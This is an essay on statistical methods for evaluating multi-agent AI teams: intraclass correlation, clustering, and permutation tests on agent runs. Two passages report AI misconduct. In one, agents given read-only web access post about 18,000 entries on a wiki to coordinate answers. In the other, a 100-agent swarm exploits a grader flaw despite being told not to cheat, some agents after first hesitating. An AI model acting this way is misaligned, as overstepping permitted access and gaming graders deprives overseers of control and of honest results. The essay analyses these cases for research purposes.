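These models use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has little data. In the simplest case, a team's own average gets a weight of B/(B + W/m) and the overall average gets the rest. At an ICC of 0.1, the team's own average gets 69% of the weight for a team of 20, and 36% for a team of five. The method also prevents large groups from dominating. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, but their estimate of overall performance was about 66%, midway between the two scores.

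They also analysed 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, on which each model they tested made about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the attempts all passed or all failed. A standard binomial model fits such results poorly, so they gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. A team study would need a similar extension if a shared discovery made whole teams succeed together.

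Choosing the prior takes particular care when there are few teams. One of the HiBayES examples uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds for the spread between subject areas. Using it for the spread between teams would mean being 95% confident in advance that teams' true pass rates have a standard deviation below about 5 percentage points, or an ICC below about 0.01. Three teams provide so little information about this spread that the prior would largely determine the margin of error. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, and they use wider priors elsewhere.

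A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared these models with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time and uses the spread of those results as the uncertainty. The Bayesian estimates of how reasoning effort affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. They are therefore more stable but not necessarily more accurate, since a strong prior also keeps estimates from changing.

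In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended a related family of models. NIST's *New Report* describes tests on 22 language models, in which the approach gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions. The approach also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A laboratory could use the same separation to learn whether a 50% pass rate comes from teams that each pass half the time or from a mix of teams that almost always pass and teams that almost always fail.

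Other researchers have adopted resampling at several levels. For agents that operate computers, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling scenarios, then their settings, then attempts, because resampling attempts alone greatly understates uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that resampling both groups and the items inside them is more conservative than resampling groups and keeping their items fixed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) instead derives formulas that carry uncertainty from single samples up to whole scenarios.

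The groups in these studies are tasks, scenarios or people who wrote several texts. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) applies the idea to simulations with many agents, resampling whole runs and then agents within each run. But because of the computation required, the researchers ran most conditions only once and resampled only the agents. The resulting intervals reflect only differences between agents within one run.

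### Testing for dependence before pooling

Some analysts first test whether the ICC differs from zero and pool the attempts if the result is not significant. Hurlbert rejected this practice, but Hopkins defended it under certain conditions. In one of his examples, three instructors each taught some students with calculators and others without. The effect of calculators had an F of 17.27 but was not significant, because the error term had only two degrees of freedom. Since the effect hardly varied between instructors, Hopkins pooled the error terms. F fell to 15.08, but with 86 degrees of freedom it was significant at the 1% level. He insisted that the preliminary test have good power, and suggested testing at the 20% or 25% level instead of 5%.

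With few teams, the preliminary test has little power. If two conditions each have three teams of 20 and the true ICC is 0.05, the false-positive rate of a pooled test rises from 5% to about 16%, but a preliminary test at the 5% level detects the dependence about 32% of the time. Testing at the 25% level raises this to about 62%, so the analyst still pools wrongly in almost four cases out of ten. With 15 teams per condition, a test at the 5% level would detect the dependence about 85% of the time.

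Larger teams make any given ICC easier to detect, but they do not solve the problem, because a smaller ICC is then enough to distort the pooled analysis. With six teams of 100, the test is about as likely to miss an ICC of 0.01 as it is to miss an ICC of 0.05 with six teams of 20, and the distortion is about the same in both cases.

Glendening (1977) simulated the whole procedure in *Operationally Defining the Assumption of Independence*. The table gives the false-positive rates for a nominal 5% test of a treatment when groups have 12 members and the ICC is about 0.08. Pooling without any preliminary test would give a rate of about 15%.

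| Groups per condition | Preliminary test at 5% | Preliminary test at 20% | Preliminary test at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 7.1% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

With two groups per condition, the preliminary test at 5% barely improves on automatic pooling. Some of the excess false positives have another cause, since the false-positive rate in that design was 7.2% even when individuals were independent. As a general rule, Glendening advised against using a preliminary test to choose the unit of analysis. Blair and Higgins also urged caution about Hopkins's pooling.

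The psychologist David Kenny is more favourable to assessing dependence and says it often helps in choosing the unit. In 1986, Kenny and Judd identified three sources of dependence: similar individuals may end up in the same group, one outside event may affect the whole group, and members may influence one another. Agents that share a server and a log are exposed to the last two, whatever a preliminary test finds. Kenny also prefers the ICC to a variance as a measure of dependence because the ICC can be negative. When the true ICC is negative, setting the estimate to zero makes the test of the treatment too cautious.

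A reliable ICC from earlier studies would be more useful than a preliminary test. Blair and Higgins (1986), in *Comment on "Statistical Power with Group Mean as the Unit of Analysis"*, noted that a known ICC allows a better test than one on group means. The analyst can then calculate the variance between teams from the variance within them, which can be estimated precisely from many attempts. With two conditions of three teams of 20, a difference would need to be about 1.98 standard errors to be significant, instead of 2.78.

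An upper limit on the ICC can also be enough. *Correcting a Significance Test for Clustering*, a 2006 working paper from Northwestern University, shows how to correct a test that ignored the groups by using a known ICC, an upper limit or a range of assumed values. Suppose each condition has three teams of 20, and 38 of 60 attempts pass with messaging and 22 of 60 without. The pooled difference is 2.92 standard errors. Dividing by the square root of the design effect reduces it to 2.09 at an ICC of 0.05 and 1.71 at 0.1, so the result is significant only if the ICC is below about 0.06. Data from these six teams cannot establish that limit, so the laboratory would need evidence from many earlier teams that did similar work and communicated in similar ways.

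## The case for letting the claim decide the unit

A laboratory that runs ten teams on one programming bug learns something about how often such teams fix that bug. From the same scores, it learns much less about other bugs and very little about teams built from another model. Some statisticians conclude that an experiment has no single correct sample size, because the number of independent units depends on what the researchers want to claim. The ten teams may count as ten units for a claim about that bug, but as only one for a claim about bugs in general.

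### Sampling and assignment

This view is best developed in economics. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the way to calculate a standard error depends on how the researchers chose their sample and how they assigned the treatment. Whether members of the same group are correlated does not by itself determine whether to cluster.

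Their argument depends on what would vary if somebody repeated the study. Suppose economists draw workers at random from a whole country and assign each one at random to job training or to a control group. Workers in the same industry may earn similar wages, but a repeat of the study would again draw workers one at a time from every industry, so standard errors clustered by industry would be too large, often by a wide margin. If the economists instead assigned whole villages, a repeat would move whole villages between conditions, so they should cluster by village.

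In census data on 2.6 million Americans, clustering by state makes the standard error for the link between college and earnings more than 20 times as large. Abadie and colleagues regard most of that increase as spurious, because the data already include every state. Their method gives a standard error about three times the unclustered one.

Their formulas simplify when groups are of equal size and researchers assign the treatment person by person within each group. Let k be the number of groups in the study and V the variance of the treatment's effect between groups. Let q be the share of all the groups the claim is about that the study includes. Differences between groups then add

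(1 − q) × V / k

to the variance of the estimated average effect. A cluster-robust standard error always includes the whole of V/k, which is right only when q is close to zero. The scores contain no information about q, so an analyst cannot settle the matter by calculating both standard errors and reporting the larger. In an earlier draft of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 groups in which a treatment helped half the groups and harmed the other half. Clustering made the standard error more than ten times as large. But the sample was a random draw of individuals from all 100 groups, and the smaller figure was the accurate one.

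With agent teams, the claim determines q. Suppose a laboratory runs three teams of 200 agents each and gives better instructions to a random half of each team. The instructions raise the pass rate by 30 points in one team and by 10 in another, but lower it by 10 in the third, so the average gain is 10 points. If the claim is about these three teams, q is 1 and the margin of error is about 8 points, which reflects only the random assignment of instructions within teams. If the claim is about any team the laboratory might start, q is practically 0. The standard error must then be calculated from the three differences, with two degrees of freedom, and the margin is about 50 points.

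A laboratory can always start another team, so the teams it has run are never a large share of the possible ones. The economists' complaint about needless clustering therefore seldom applies to claims about new runs, and on those claims the economists agree with people who count each team once. Both groups also agree when the laboratory assigns messaging to whole teams, even if the claim is only about the effect on the teams in the study. Nobody can observe how a team with messaging would have done without it, so the comparison still depends on which teams happened to get it.

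### When teammates get different treatments

The example of the three large teams assumed that each agent has two possible results, one with the better instructions and one without. Abadie and colleagues make that assumption throughout. It fails if agents share what they know, because an agent's result then also depends on which teammates have the instructions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to hand out the instructions in a team of 20, and an agent could in principle have a different result under each.

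Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, developed a way to study such cases with infectious diseases in mind, where one person's risk depends on who else is vaccinated. In their design, researchers first assign each group a treatment rate at random, such as 0% or 50%, and then choose at random which members get the treatment.

The design separates four effects, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) defines. Suppose agents pass 30% of the time in teams where nobody has the better instructions. In teams where half the agents have them, the agents with the better instructions pass 70% of the time, and their teammates, who can read their notes, pass 60%.

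| Effect | Comparison | Size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Agents with and without the instructions, within half-treated teams | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Indirect | Agents without the instructions, in half-treated and untreated teams | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Total | Agents with the instructions in half-treated teams, and agents in untreated teams | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Overall | All agents in half-treated teams, and agents in untreated teams | 65 − 30 = 35 |

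The instructions more than doubled the teams' pass rate, but a laboratory that ran only half-treated teams would measure a gain of 10 points and might drop the instructions as not worth the trouble. Comparing early and late readers of a shared log has the same weakness, because it leaves out whatever the early readers passed on to the late ones.

The unit also depends on which effect is being estimated. Every half-treated team provides its own estimate of the direct effect. Estimating the other three effects requires comparing teams with different treatment rates, so the number of teams at each rate limits the precision of those estimates.

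These estimates assume that groups do not influence one another, which *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) calls partial interference, and that only the number of treated teammates matters, not which ones they are. Without some extra assumption like the second, researchers have no valid estimate of the variance. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten agents out of 20, and each team shows the result of only one. The second assumption is doubtful for agents, since instructing the one agent whose notes everybody reads may have more effect than instructing nine others.

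*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) requires less of the experimental design than earlier work. It defines an average direct effect and an average indirect effect that researchers can estimate from a single experiment, without first specifying a set of alternative treatment policies. If researchers assign treatment to each unit independently at random, the two effects add up to the total effect of a simple policy change.

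The partial interference assumption can also fail when agents have internet access. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a web-search task in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool results. An analyst who treated those agents as separate would have overcounted the independent units, because all the agents that could reach the wiki were effectively one team.

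### Four claims from the same scores

A team's pass rate can support four kinds of claim, each broader than the last. The narrowest is that 60% of attempts in these runs fixed the bug. The second is that new runs of the same setup would also average 60%. The third extends the figure to new tasks, such as other bugs of the same kind, and the fourth extends it to teams built from other models. Each broader claim adds a source of variation (runs, then tasks, then models), and the study needs replicates of every source its claim covers.

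The variance formula for teams extends to these cases. Suppose a laboratory tests one model on b tasks, runs each task r times, and summarizes each run by its pass rate. Let R be the variance between runs of the same task, T the variance between tasks' long-run pass rates, and M the variance between models. The last two columns assume ten tasks and standard deviations of 30 points between runs, 20 between tasks and 15 between models.

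| Claim about | One replicate | Variance of the average | Standard error, 5 runs per task | Standard error, 1,000 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These runs | None needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New runs of the same tasks | A run from a fresh start | R/(b × r) | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| New tasks | A task | T/b + R/(b × r) | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| New models | A model | M + T/b + R/(b × r) | 16.8 | 16.3 |

The description of these runs has no sampling error because it covers only attempts the laboratory has counted, though the grader may have made mistakes. Going from 50 runs to 10,000 makes the estimate for the ten tasks extremely precise but barely improves the estimate for new tasks. The last row is worse than it looks because a laboratory with one model cannot estimate M, so the 15 points had to come from somewhere else. The formulas also leave out the possibility that a task is hard for one model and easy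 for another, which adds another term when the claim extends to new models.

Teams built from the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can therefore be independent for a claim about new runs and dependent for a claim about new models. Independence depends on which long-run average the analyst takes as known. For new runs, that average is this model's own pass rate. If the laboratory knows this rate is 70%, a good result from one team does not change what it should expect from another team with a fresh start. The shared weights are part of the setup, so their effect is already included in the 70%.

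For a claim about new models, the baseline is the average pass rate over all the models in question. Suppose that average is 50% and the tested model's pass rate is 70%. Someone who knows only the average and sees one team do well should suspect that its model is better than most, and expect the next team with the same weights to do well too. The model's 20-point advantage is luck shared by all its runs, just as tᵢ is luck shared by teammates within a run, so thirty runs from one set of weights form a single cluster.

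Runs of one model also need some randomness to be independent. If the software always picks the model's most likely next word and nothing else varies, a new run may repeat the old one. The number of models can also exceed the number of independent units, because two models that a company has adapted from the same base model are likely to share strengths and faults. Nobody can randomly sample models that do not exist yet, so a claim about next year's models always rests partly on judgement.

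One objection to this view is that it gives researchers too much freedom. A researcher with three teams could calculate a narrow margin of error for those three and then write a headline about agent teams in general. People who count each team once prevent this by fixing the unit in advance. But their rule allows a different mistake. A researcher could run 30 teams on one bug, correctly report a sample size of 30, and let readers take the result as a finding about programming. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by stating the claim before the runs start and keeping to it in their conclusions.

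### Tasks and starting positions as units

Two studies from 2026 chose a unit larger than the team. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decision problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code, and divided the facts needed for each decision among a team's agents. Across eight models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single model given all the facts.

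They also asked whether the best way for agents to communicate depends on how the facts are spread. They used a logistic regression with terms for the model and for 11 families of problems, and clustered the standard errors by problem. There were at most 329 problems, and each appeared in many episodes with different models and communication rules. Every episode was a separate run, so counting each team once would have treated every episode as a unit. But if one team fails a problem, others are likely to fail it too, which matters if the claim is about new problems. With standard errors clustered by problem, the best communication rule still depended on how the facts were spread (p < 0.001).

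Clustering by problem supports a claim about new problems from the same families, for these eight models. The terms for each model account for overall differences in performance between models, but they do not show how much the effect of a communication rule would vary among other models. That effect can vary enough to reverse a ranking. When Qwen3 models filled every role, teams whose agents spoke in turn did better than teams whose agents all answered at once. When Park and colleagues replaced only the final decision maker with GPT-5.5, the teams that answered at once did best.

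Extending a result to new kinds of task is also risky. Park and colleagues trained agents jointly on problems about commercial contracts, and the agents' score on a validation set of 36 such problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. On 26 problems about merger agreements, their score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) used starting positions as units. In its simulation, four defenders controlled by language models protect an area against two or four intruders. The study compared three ways of organising the defenders under five network conditions. Each combination was run with each number of intruders from 30 random seeds, which made 900 episodes, each with a freshly started team. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a simulation, here including where everyone starts and which messages get lost.

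Ullah and colleagues counted 30 units, one per seed, rather than 900, because episodes with the same seed share a starting situation that may be easy or hard to defend. To compare two ways of organising the defenders, they averaged the differences between matched episodes within each seed, then calculated a confidence interval from the 30 averages, with 29 degrees of freedom. Intruders got through in 32% of episodes when one commander assigned all the tasks and in 15% when the defenders divided tasks by auction. The difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 9 to 24.

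Treating the 480 episodes in that comparison as independent would have given a margin of about 7 points either way, almost the same as the reported one. This is because matching episodes by seed cancels much of their shared difficulty. The seed is still the right unit for a claim about new starting positions, since how much clustering changes the answer doesn't determine whether it is correct.

The study has much less evidence for its advice about types of model. When Ullah and colleagues gave a low-cost model more control over the auction, intruders got through in 53% of episodes instead of 15%. The interval for this increase, 30 to 45 points, describes how much the result might change with new starting positions. But they tested only one low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and only one they called near-frontier, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the sample size for a claim about low-cost models in general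 is one.

### One run of 100 agents

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) studies a single large team. According to Clark, the researchers set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that passed the grader.

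In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and others learned of it from the library and later from messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
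| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained to the organisers |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the flaw |

One run is enough to establish that this can happen. It provides one counterexample to the belief that an explicit ban would stop such agents from cheating, and 24 to the belief that agents would never report one another. The library's records, the messages and the agents' notes also let the researchers trace the flaw from its discovery to its use by others. More runs might show other ways for a flaw to spread, but they would not make that history more certain.

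The same records are weaker evidence about causes. One agent that used the flaw wrote that the threatened penalty now looked like a bluff, since others had gone unpunished. Agents also competed for a shrinking supply of problems, because each problem closed once an agent submitted an accepted proof. Competition is a plausible reason for the conversions, but testing it would require runs in which solved problems stayed open to everyone. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. The first agent found the flaw without copying anyone, so some cheating could happen without a library, but only runs with communication switched off could show whether 14 agents would have cheated.

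The headline's 14% correctly describes the run, but it is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The usual formula would put a margin of 7 points around it, but that formula assumes 100 independent attempts. Here the converts were reacting to what the exploiters had done, and most agents that learned of the flaw did so because one agent had found it. The result therefore depends heavily on a single event, as it does when a whole team shares a shortcut. The share might have been zero if that agent had missed the flaw. Had it found the flaw ten minutes into the run, when more problems were still open, many more agents might have had the chance to use it.

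The cheating rate also depends on which agents are counted. Fourteen agents used the flaw, which is 14% of all 100 agents but 37% of the 38 that knew about it. The other 62 never had to decide whether to cheat. Neither percentage is a fixed property of the model, because both depend on how many problems there were, how fast news of the flaw spread and when it was discovered.

The researchers had set out to study how agents collaborate and wrote about cheating because it occurred in this run. A run in which nobody found the flaw would probably not have led to a paper on whistleblowing, so published cases cannot be treated as a random sample of runs.

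The Next Web reports that the behaviour also appeared in independent runs, so it is much less likely to have been a fluke. The article gives neither the number of runs nor the share of agents that cheated in each. Cheating in three of three runs would suggest that this setup usually leads to cheating, while three of thirty would suggest that it seldom does. Estimating the rate requires the results of every run, including those without cheating.

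## A controlled test of whether interaction breaks independence

In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents stay independent once they talk to one another. They compared interacting copies of one model with copies that did not interact, and concluded that each interacting group is one replicate, however many agents it contains. They found clear evidence that taking part in the discussions changes the agents, but much weaker evidence that agents in the same run have correlated results.

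### The experiment

Each run had eight agents, all copies of the language model Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. In one scenario, Greenfield, they formed a committee that divided a $10 million community grant among five areas, such as education and green spaces. In the other, Riverton, they divided $5 million that a manufacturing and technology firm had set aside for its transition to AI. In most conditions, the agents got private briefs with data favouring some areas over others. For example, one Riverton brief stressed efficiency and technology, while the other stressed training and support for employees.

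In the main talking condition, agents with briefs talked for 30 rounds in two groups of four that had no contact with each other. In the silent condition, agents got the same briefs but never talked. Two more conditions repeated this comparison without briefs. Each talking run therefore contained two teams, but Zheng and colleagues count it as one unit. This is safer because a server fault, for instance, could affect both teams.

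The outcome was each agent's personality drift, which had nothing to do with budgets. Before and after each run, every agent answered the BFI-10, a ten-question personality inventory written for people, which gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in the five scores, so it can range from 0 to 20. One talking agent in Riverton went from 3.5 to 2.5 on extraversion and from 4.0 to 3.5 on agreeableness, and its other scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.5. Silent agents drift too, because the model's answers are partly random.

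### Rebuilding the main result

The table lists the average drift of the eight agents in each run, from lowest to highest.

| Scenario | Condition | Average drift in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | Talking | 1.38, 1.50, 1.56, 1.63, 1.63, 1.81, 1.88, 2.06 | 1.680 |
| Greenfield | Silent | 0.38, 0.63, 0.63, 1.00, 1.19 | 0.763 |
| Riverton | Talking | 0.94, 1.31, 1.44, 1.56, 1.56, 1.75, 2.06, 2.38 | 1.625 |
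| Riverton | Silent | 0.38, 0.69, 0.69, 0.88, 0.94 | 0.713 |

The difference is 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton. Zheng and colleagues tested both with a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences under every possible assignment of the condition labels. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 runs are labelled silent. In Greenfield, every talking run drifted more than every silent run, and no other assignment gives as large a gap in either direction. Labelling the five highest runs as silent gives a gap of 0.77 in the opposite direction. The p-value is therefore 1/1,287, or 0.0008, the smallest this design can produce.

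In Riverton, the lowest talking run and the highest silent run both had a drift of 0.9375, so swapping their labels leaves the gap unchanged. Three other choices of labels give a gap at least as large in the opposite direction. Including the actual labeling, that makes five choices out of 1,287, for a p-value of 0.0039.

Zheng and colleagues also put the same questions to the saved agents with the randomness in their answers switched off, and the differences grew to 1.23 and 1.09. These answers come from the same runs, so they don't increase the sample size, but they make it unlikely that random answering produced the gap. However, in the silent condition without briefs, the agents also divided the budget with no randomness. All three runs gave identical answers, so they provide no more information about the budget than one run would.

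### The same scores by agent and by run

Zheng and colleagues originally analysed the drift by agent, then reanalysed it by run and published both versions. Because every run has eight agents, the two analyses give the same differences but different p-values. The last two rows come from extra runs without the step that sorts each agent's memories into types.

| Comparison | Scenario | Runs | Difference | p by agent | p by run |
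|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking and silent, both with briefs | Greenfield | 8 and 5 | +0.92 | < 10⁻⁷ | 0.0008 |
| Talking and silent, both with briefs | Riverton | 8 and 5 | +0.91 | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.0039 |
| Talking and silent, no briefs | Greenfield | 5 and 3 | +1.23 | < 10⁻⁵ | 0.0179 |
| Talking and silent, no briefs | Riverton | 5 and 3 | +0.38 | 0.080 | 0.607 |
| Briefs and no briefs, both silent | Greenfield | 5 and 3 | −0.43 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
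| Talking with briefs, and silent without | Greenfield | 8 and 3 | +0.49 | 0.007 | 0.0303 |
| Talking with briefs, and silent without | Riverton | 8 and 3 | +0.65 | 0.002 | 0.0545 |
| The same, without memory sorting | Greenfield | 3 and 3 | +1.71 | < 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 |
| The same, without memory sorting | Riverton | 3 and 3 | +0.96 | 0.0019 | 0.10 |

Eight of the nine differences are significant at the 5% level when agents are the unit of analysis, but four are significant when runs are the unit. An analyst who counted agents would have reported that a private brief makes silent agents in Greenfield answer more steadily (p = 0.014), but the p-value by run is 0.125. Some run-level p-values are already as low as the number of runs allows. The 0.0179 for talking without briefs is 1/56, the minimum for five runs against three. In the last two rows, every talking run drifted more than every silent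 one, but the p-value for three runs against three cannot fall below 0.10.

For the main result, very little of the gap between the last two columns reflects dependence. The published run means and ICCs imply a standard error for the Greenfield difference of about 0.158 by agent and 0.166 by run, an increase of only 5%. The p-value rises from below 10⁻⁷ to 0.0008 mostly because 0.0008 is the smallest p-value a permutation test on these 13 runs can give. In Riverton, the standard error rises by about 12%, from 0.165 to 0.185.

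The result is different when agents in Riverton talk without briefs. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.81 when calculated by agent and from −0.21 to 1.11 when calculated by run, which is 1.6 times as wide. With eight agents per run, that increase would require an ICC of roughly 0.2. Eight runs are too few to trust this estimate, but it is higher than any ICC in the paper.

### A shift in the average is not dependence

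The extra drift doesn't prove that talking agents have lost their independence, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as proof. Suppose eight pupils study the same book alone, in separate rooms. All eight may do better in the exam than pupils who never saw the book, but this doesn't make their results correlated. If one pupil did unusually well compared with others who read the book, that wouldn't help us predict how the other seven did.

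The random-intercept model has separate terms for the effect of the condition and for the luck each team shares, and either can be large while the other is small. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas et al., 2024) describes a British trial of a new way of scoring risk in 22,473 heart patients at 38 hospitals. The recommended care reached 77.3% of patients with the new scoring and 75.3% without it. A test that ignored hospitals would have given a p-value below 0.001, but including hospitals in the model gave 0.56. The scoring had no detectable effect, while patients at the same hospital were strongly alike.

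In the solo control, each agent with a brief worked through 30 rounds alone. In every round, it reasoned about the budget, reconsidered from another angle and stated its best current view. It was told not to address or imagine anyone else. Zheng and colleagues used the same number of model calls as in the talking runs, but they did not match the amount of text, because they had not recorded it for the talking runs. They made five solo runs per scenario.

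| Condition (all with briefs) | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| Solo reasoning | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Talking | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Solo minus silent | +0.688 (p = 0.016) | +0.713 (p = 0.008) |
| Talking minus solo | +0.230 (p = 0.14) | +0.200 (p = 0.39) |

Solo reasoning produces about three quarters of the drift that the paper attributes to interaction and offers as evidence of lost independence. The remaining drift could be zero, but its confidence intervals reach up to about 0.5 in both scenarios, so interaction may well add something. The solo drift matters more for the question of independence, because solo agents cannot influence one another and their average still moved by about 0.7.

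The direction of the changes also suggests that talking shifted the average. Extraversion and neuroticism each moved in the same direction in all eight talking runs in Greenfield, as did agreeableness in all eight in Riverton. If chance events in each conversation had determined which way its members moved, the direction would have varied more between runs.

### How alike the agents in a run were

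The ICC measures dependence more directly because it compares runs within a single condition. Zheng and colleagues report four values, all for the main model. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each and compares the standard deviation of the run averages with the value expected from independent agents.

| Scenario | Condition | Runs | ICC | 95% interval | Spread of run averages | Spread if agents were independent |
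|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | Talking | 8 | −0.079 | −0.12 to 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Greenfield | Silent | 5 | 0.129 | −0.04 to 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Riverton | Talking | 8 | 0.034 | −0.07 to 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Riverton | Silent | 5 | 0.043 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The intervals use a method from Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, which is exact if scores are normally distributed. Drift cannot fall below zero, so the results here are approximate. For the silent agents in Greenfield, the calculation has three steps:

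1. Convert the ICC into a ratio of the variation between runs to the variation within them. With eight agents to a run, this is F = (1 + 7 × ICC) / (1 − ICC) = 1.903 / 0.871 = 2.18.
2. Divide F by the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the F distribution with 4 and 35 degrees of freedom, which are 3.18 and 0.119. This gives 0.69 and 18.4.
3. Convert each result r back with (r − 1) / (r + 7), which gives −0.04 and 0.69.

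At the upper end, the design effect would be 5.8, and the 40 silent agents would count as about seven independent ones. At an ICC of zero, they would count as all 40. Billot and colleagues warn that ICC estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters, and with only five runs here, almost any value in the practical range remains possible. Only the talking agents in Greenfield have a usefully low upper limit, 0.09, which gives a design effect of about 1.6.

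The largest ICC comes from agents that never interacted, and in both scenarios silent agents have a higher estimate than talking ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the paper's conclusion. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that talking makes agents less alike. The silent agents' 0.129 could easily be chance, or it could come from something they shared, such as the state of the server. Zheng and colleagues did not fully log such details in the earlier runs.

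*Counting Teams, Not Attempts* sets the negative ICC to zero when calculating effective sample sizes. Its table therefore counts the 64 talking agents in Greenfield as 64, even though they are its clearest example of broken independence. Medical researchers also set negative estimates to zero in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations*, attributing them to sampling error.

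These low values don't prove independence either. Each talking agent had seven others in its run but talked with only three of them. If the correlation is 0.2 among agents that talk and zero otherwise, the ICC for the whole run is 0.2 × 3/7, or about 0.09. The two groups also had different briefs. If one brief causes more drift than the other, the added variation within each run lowers the ICC, possibly below zero. Finally, drift measures the size of a change but not its direction. If all members of one group became more extraverted and all members of another became less so by the same amount, their answers would be strongly correlated within groups, but both groups would show the same drift. Zheng and colleagues released the agents' raw answers, so other researchers could calculate the ICC for each trait within groups of four.

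Miller describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale between counting each cluster once and counting every score in full. Treating each group as one replicate, whatever its size, puts every multi-agent study at the first end of that scale, but the estimates for these groups of eight are much closer to counting every score in full.

For very large groups, though, the paper's advice is sounder than its argument. At the ICC of 0.034 estimated for talking agents in Riverton, a million agents would count as only about 29 independent ones, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ICC. Zheng and colleagues have such cases in mind when they criticise confidence intervals calculated over posts and comments from one run of OASIS, a simulated social network. Nobody knows whether the ICC would stay at 0.034 in a population that large, since most of its members would never meet.

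### Signs that talking agents grew alike

The agents' words provide better evidence of dependence. Every five rounds, Zheng and colleagues asked the agents what they believed and measured how many words each answer shared with answers from the agent's own group and from the other group. In Greenfield, the difference between the two overlaps rose from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30 among talking agents with briefs, and from 0.027 to 0.109 among those without. It also rose in Riverton, but stayed flat or fell among solo agents. When all eight agents could talk to one another, the difference stayed near zero, as expected if contact causes it.

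Here the agents became more like the ones they talked to than like the others in the same run, which a shift in the overall average cannot explain. But part of this convergence is shared vocabulary, and the researchers devised the measure after the runs had finished. The measure also concerns the topic under discussion, so agents could agree on how to describe a budget and still give uncorrelated answers to a personality questionnaire.

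The agents also predicted how others would divide the budget. In Greenfield, their predictions were off by an average of 4.18 percentage points per area for a member of their own group and 7.10 for a member of the other group. In Riverton, the errors were 3.25 and 6.15. The p-values are 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the test counts 64 agents in each scenario, a practice the paper warns against. With eight runs, the lowest possible p-value for a one-sided test of this kind is 1/256, or 0.004. The main difference is large enough that it would probably remain significant if the test counted runs, but a weaker one might not. For example, among Greenfield agents without briefs, the advantage in predicting their own group was 0.69 points, with a p-value of 0.049 when counted by agent.

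Even a run-level version would show only that information had passed between partners, which is one way for results to become dependent. It would not show that agents understand their partners better, since each agent had heard from its partner but not from the other target.

### Nine models

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison of talking and silent agents, both with briefs, on eight other models.

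| Model | Runs, talking and silent | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-122B (main study) | 8 and 5 | +0.92 (p = 0.0008) | +0.91 (p = 0.0039) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 and 5 | +1.65 (p = 0.0008) | +1.29 (p = 0.0008) |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.63 (p = 0.0008) | +0.84 (p = 0.0008) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 and 5 | +0.53 (p = 0.11) | +1.13 (p = 0.0008) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.11 (p = 0.11) | +0.00 (p = 1.00) |
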